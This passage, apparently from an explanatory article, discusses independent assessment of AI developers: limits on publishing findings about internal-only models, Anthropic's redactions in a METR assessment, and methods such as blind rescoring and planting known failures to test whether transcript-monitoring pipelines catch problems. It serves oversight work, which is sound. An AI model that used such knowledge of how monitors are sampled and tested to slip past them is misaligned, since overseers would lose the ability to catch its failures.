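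The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most significant restriction. As Apollo Research points out, tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. If Transluce finds a serious flaw in how OpenAI tests an unreleased model, the public will not learn of it from the report. The full findings still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the development team will see them.

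Redactions can also leave readers with a conclusion they cannot check. METR's first major assessment under its new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It states that METR could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose this and listed, as far as it could, the kinds of evidence that were missing. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, states that, with noted exceptions, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Readers of the Anthropic assessment have to trust METR's judgment more, though that is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

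One example suggests that outside scrutiny finds problems that internal review misses. Anthropic's fourth cybersecurity incident was discovered only because the company was collecting material for METR. An assessor's request for a complete set of records can expose such a gap in internal review without anyone having to judge a difficult case.

Assessors still can't read everything, and six people with 481 million transcripts will use models to search them. Assessors also face the same hard cases as the company's experts. But they can make the company's sample more trustworthy by drawing it themselves from a full list of runs and rescoring it without seeing the original verdicts. They could also plant known failures that neither the pipeline's operators nor its reviewers expect, and count how many reach the person who decides on the release. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said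 of Anthropic's arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second team can't repeat an assessor's test, nobody can check the assessor's judgment either.
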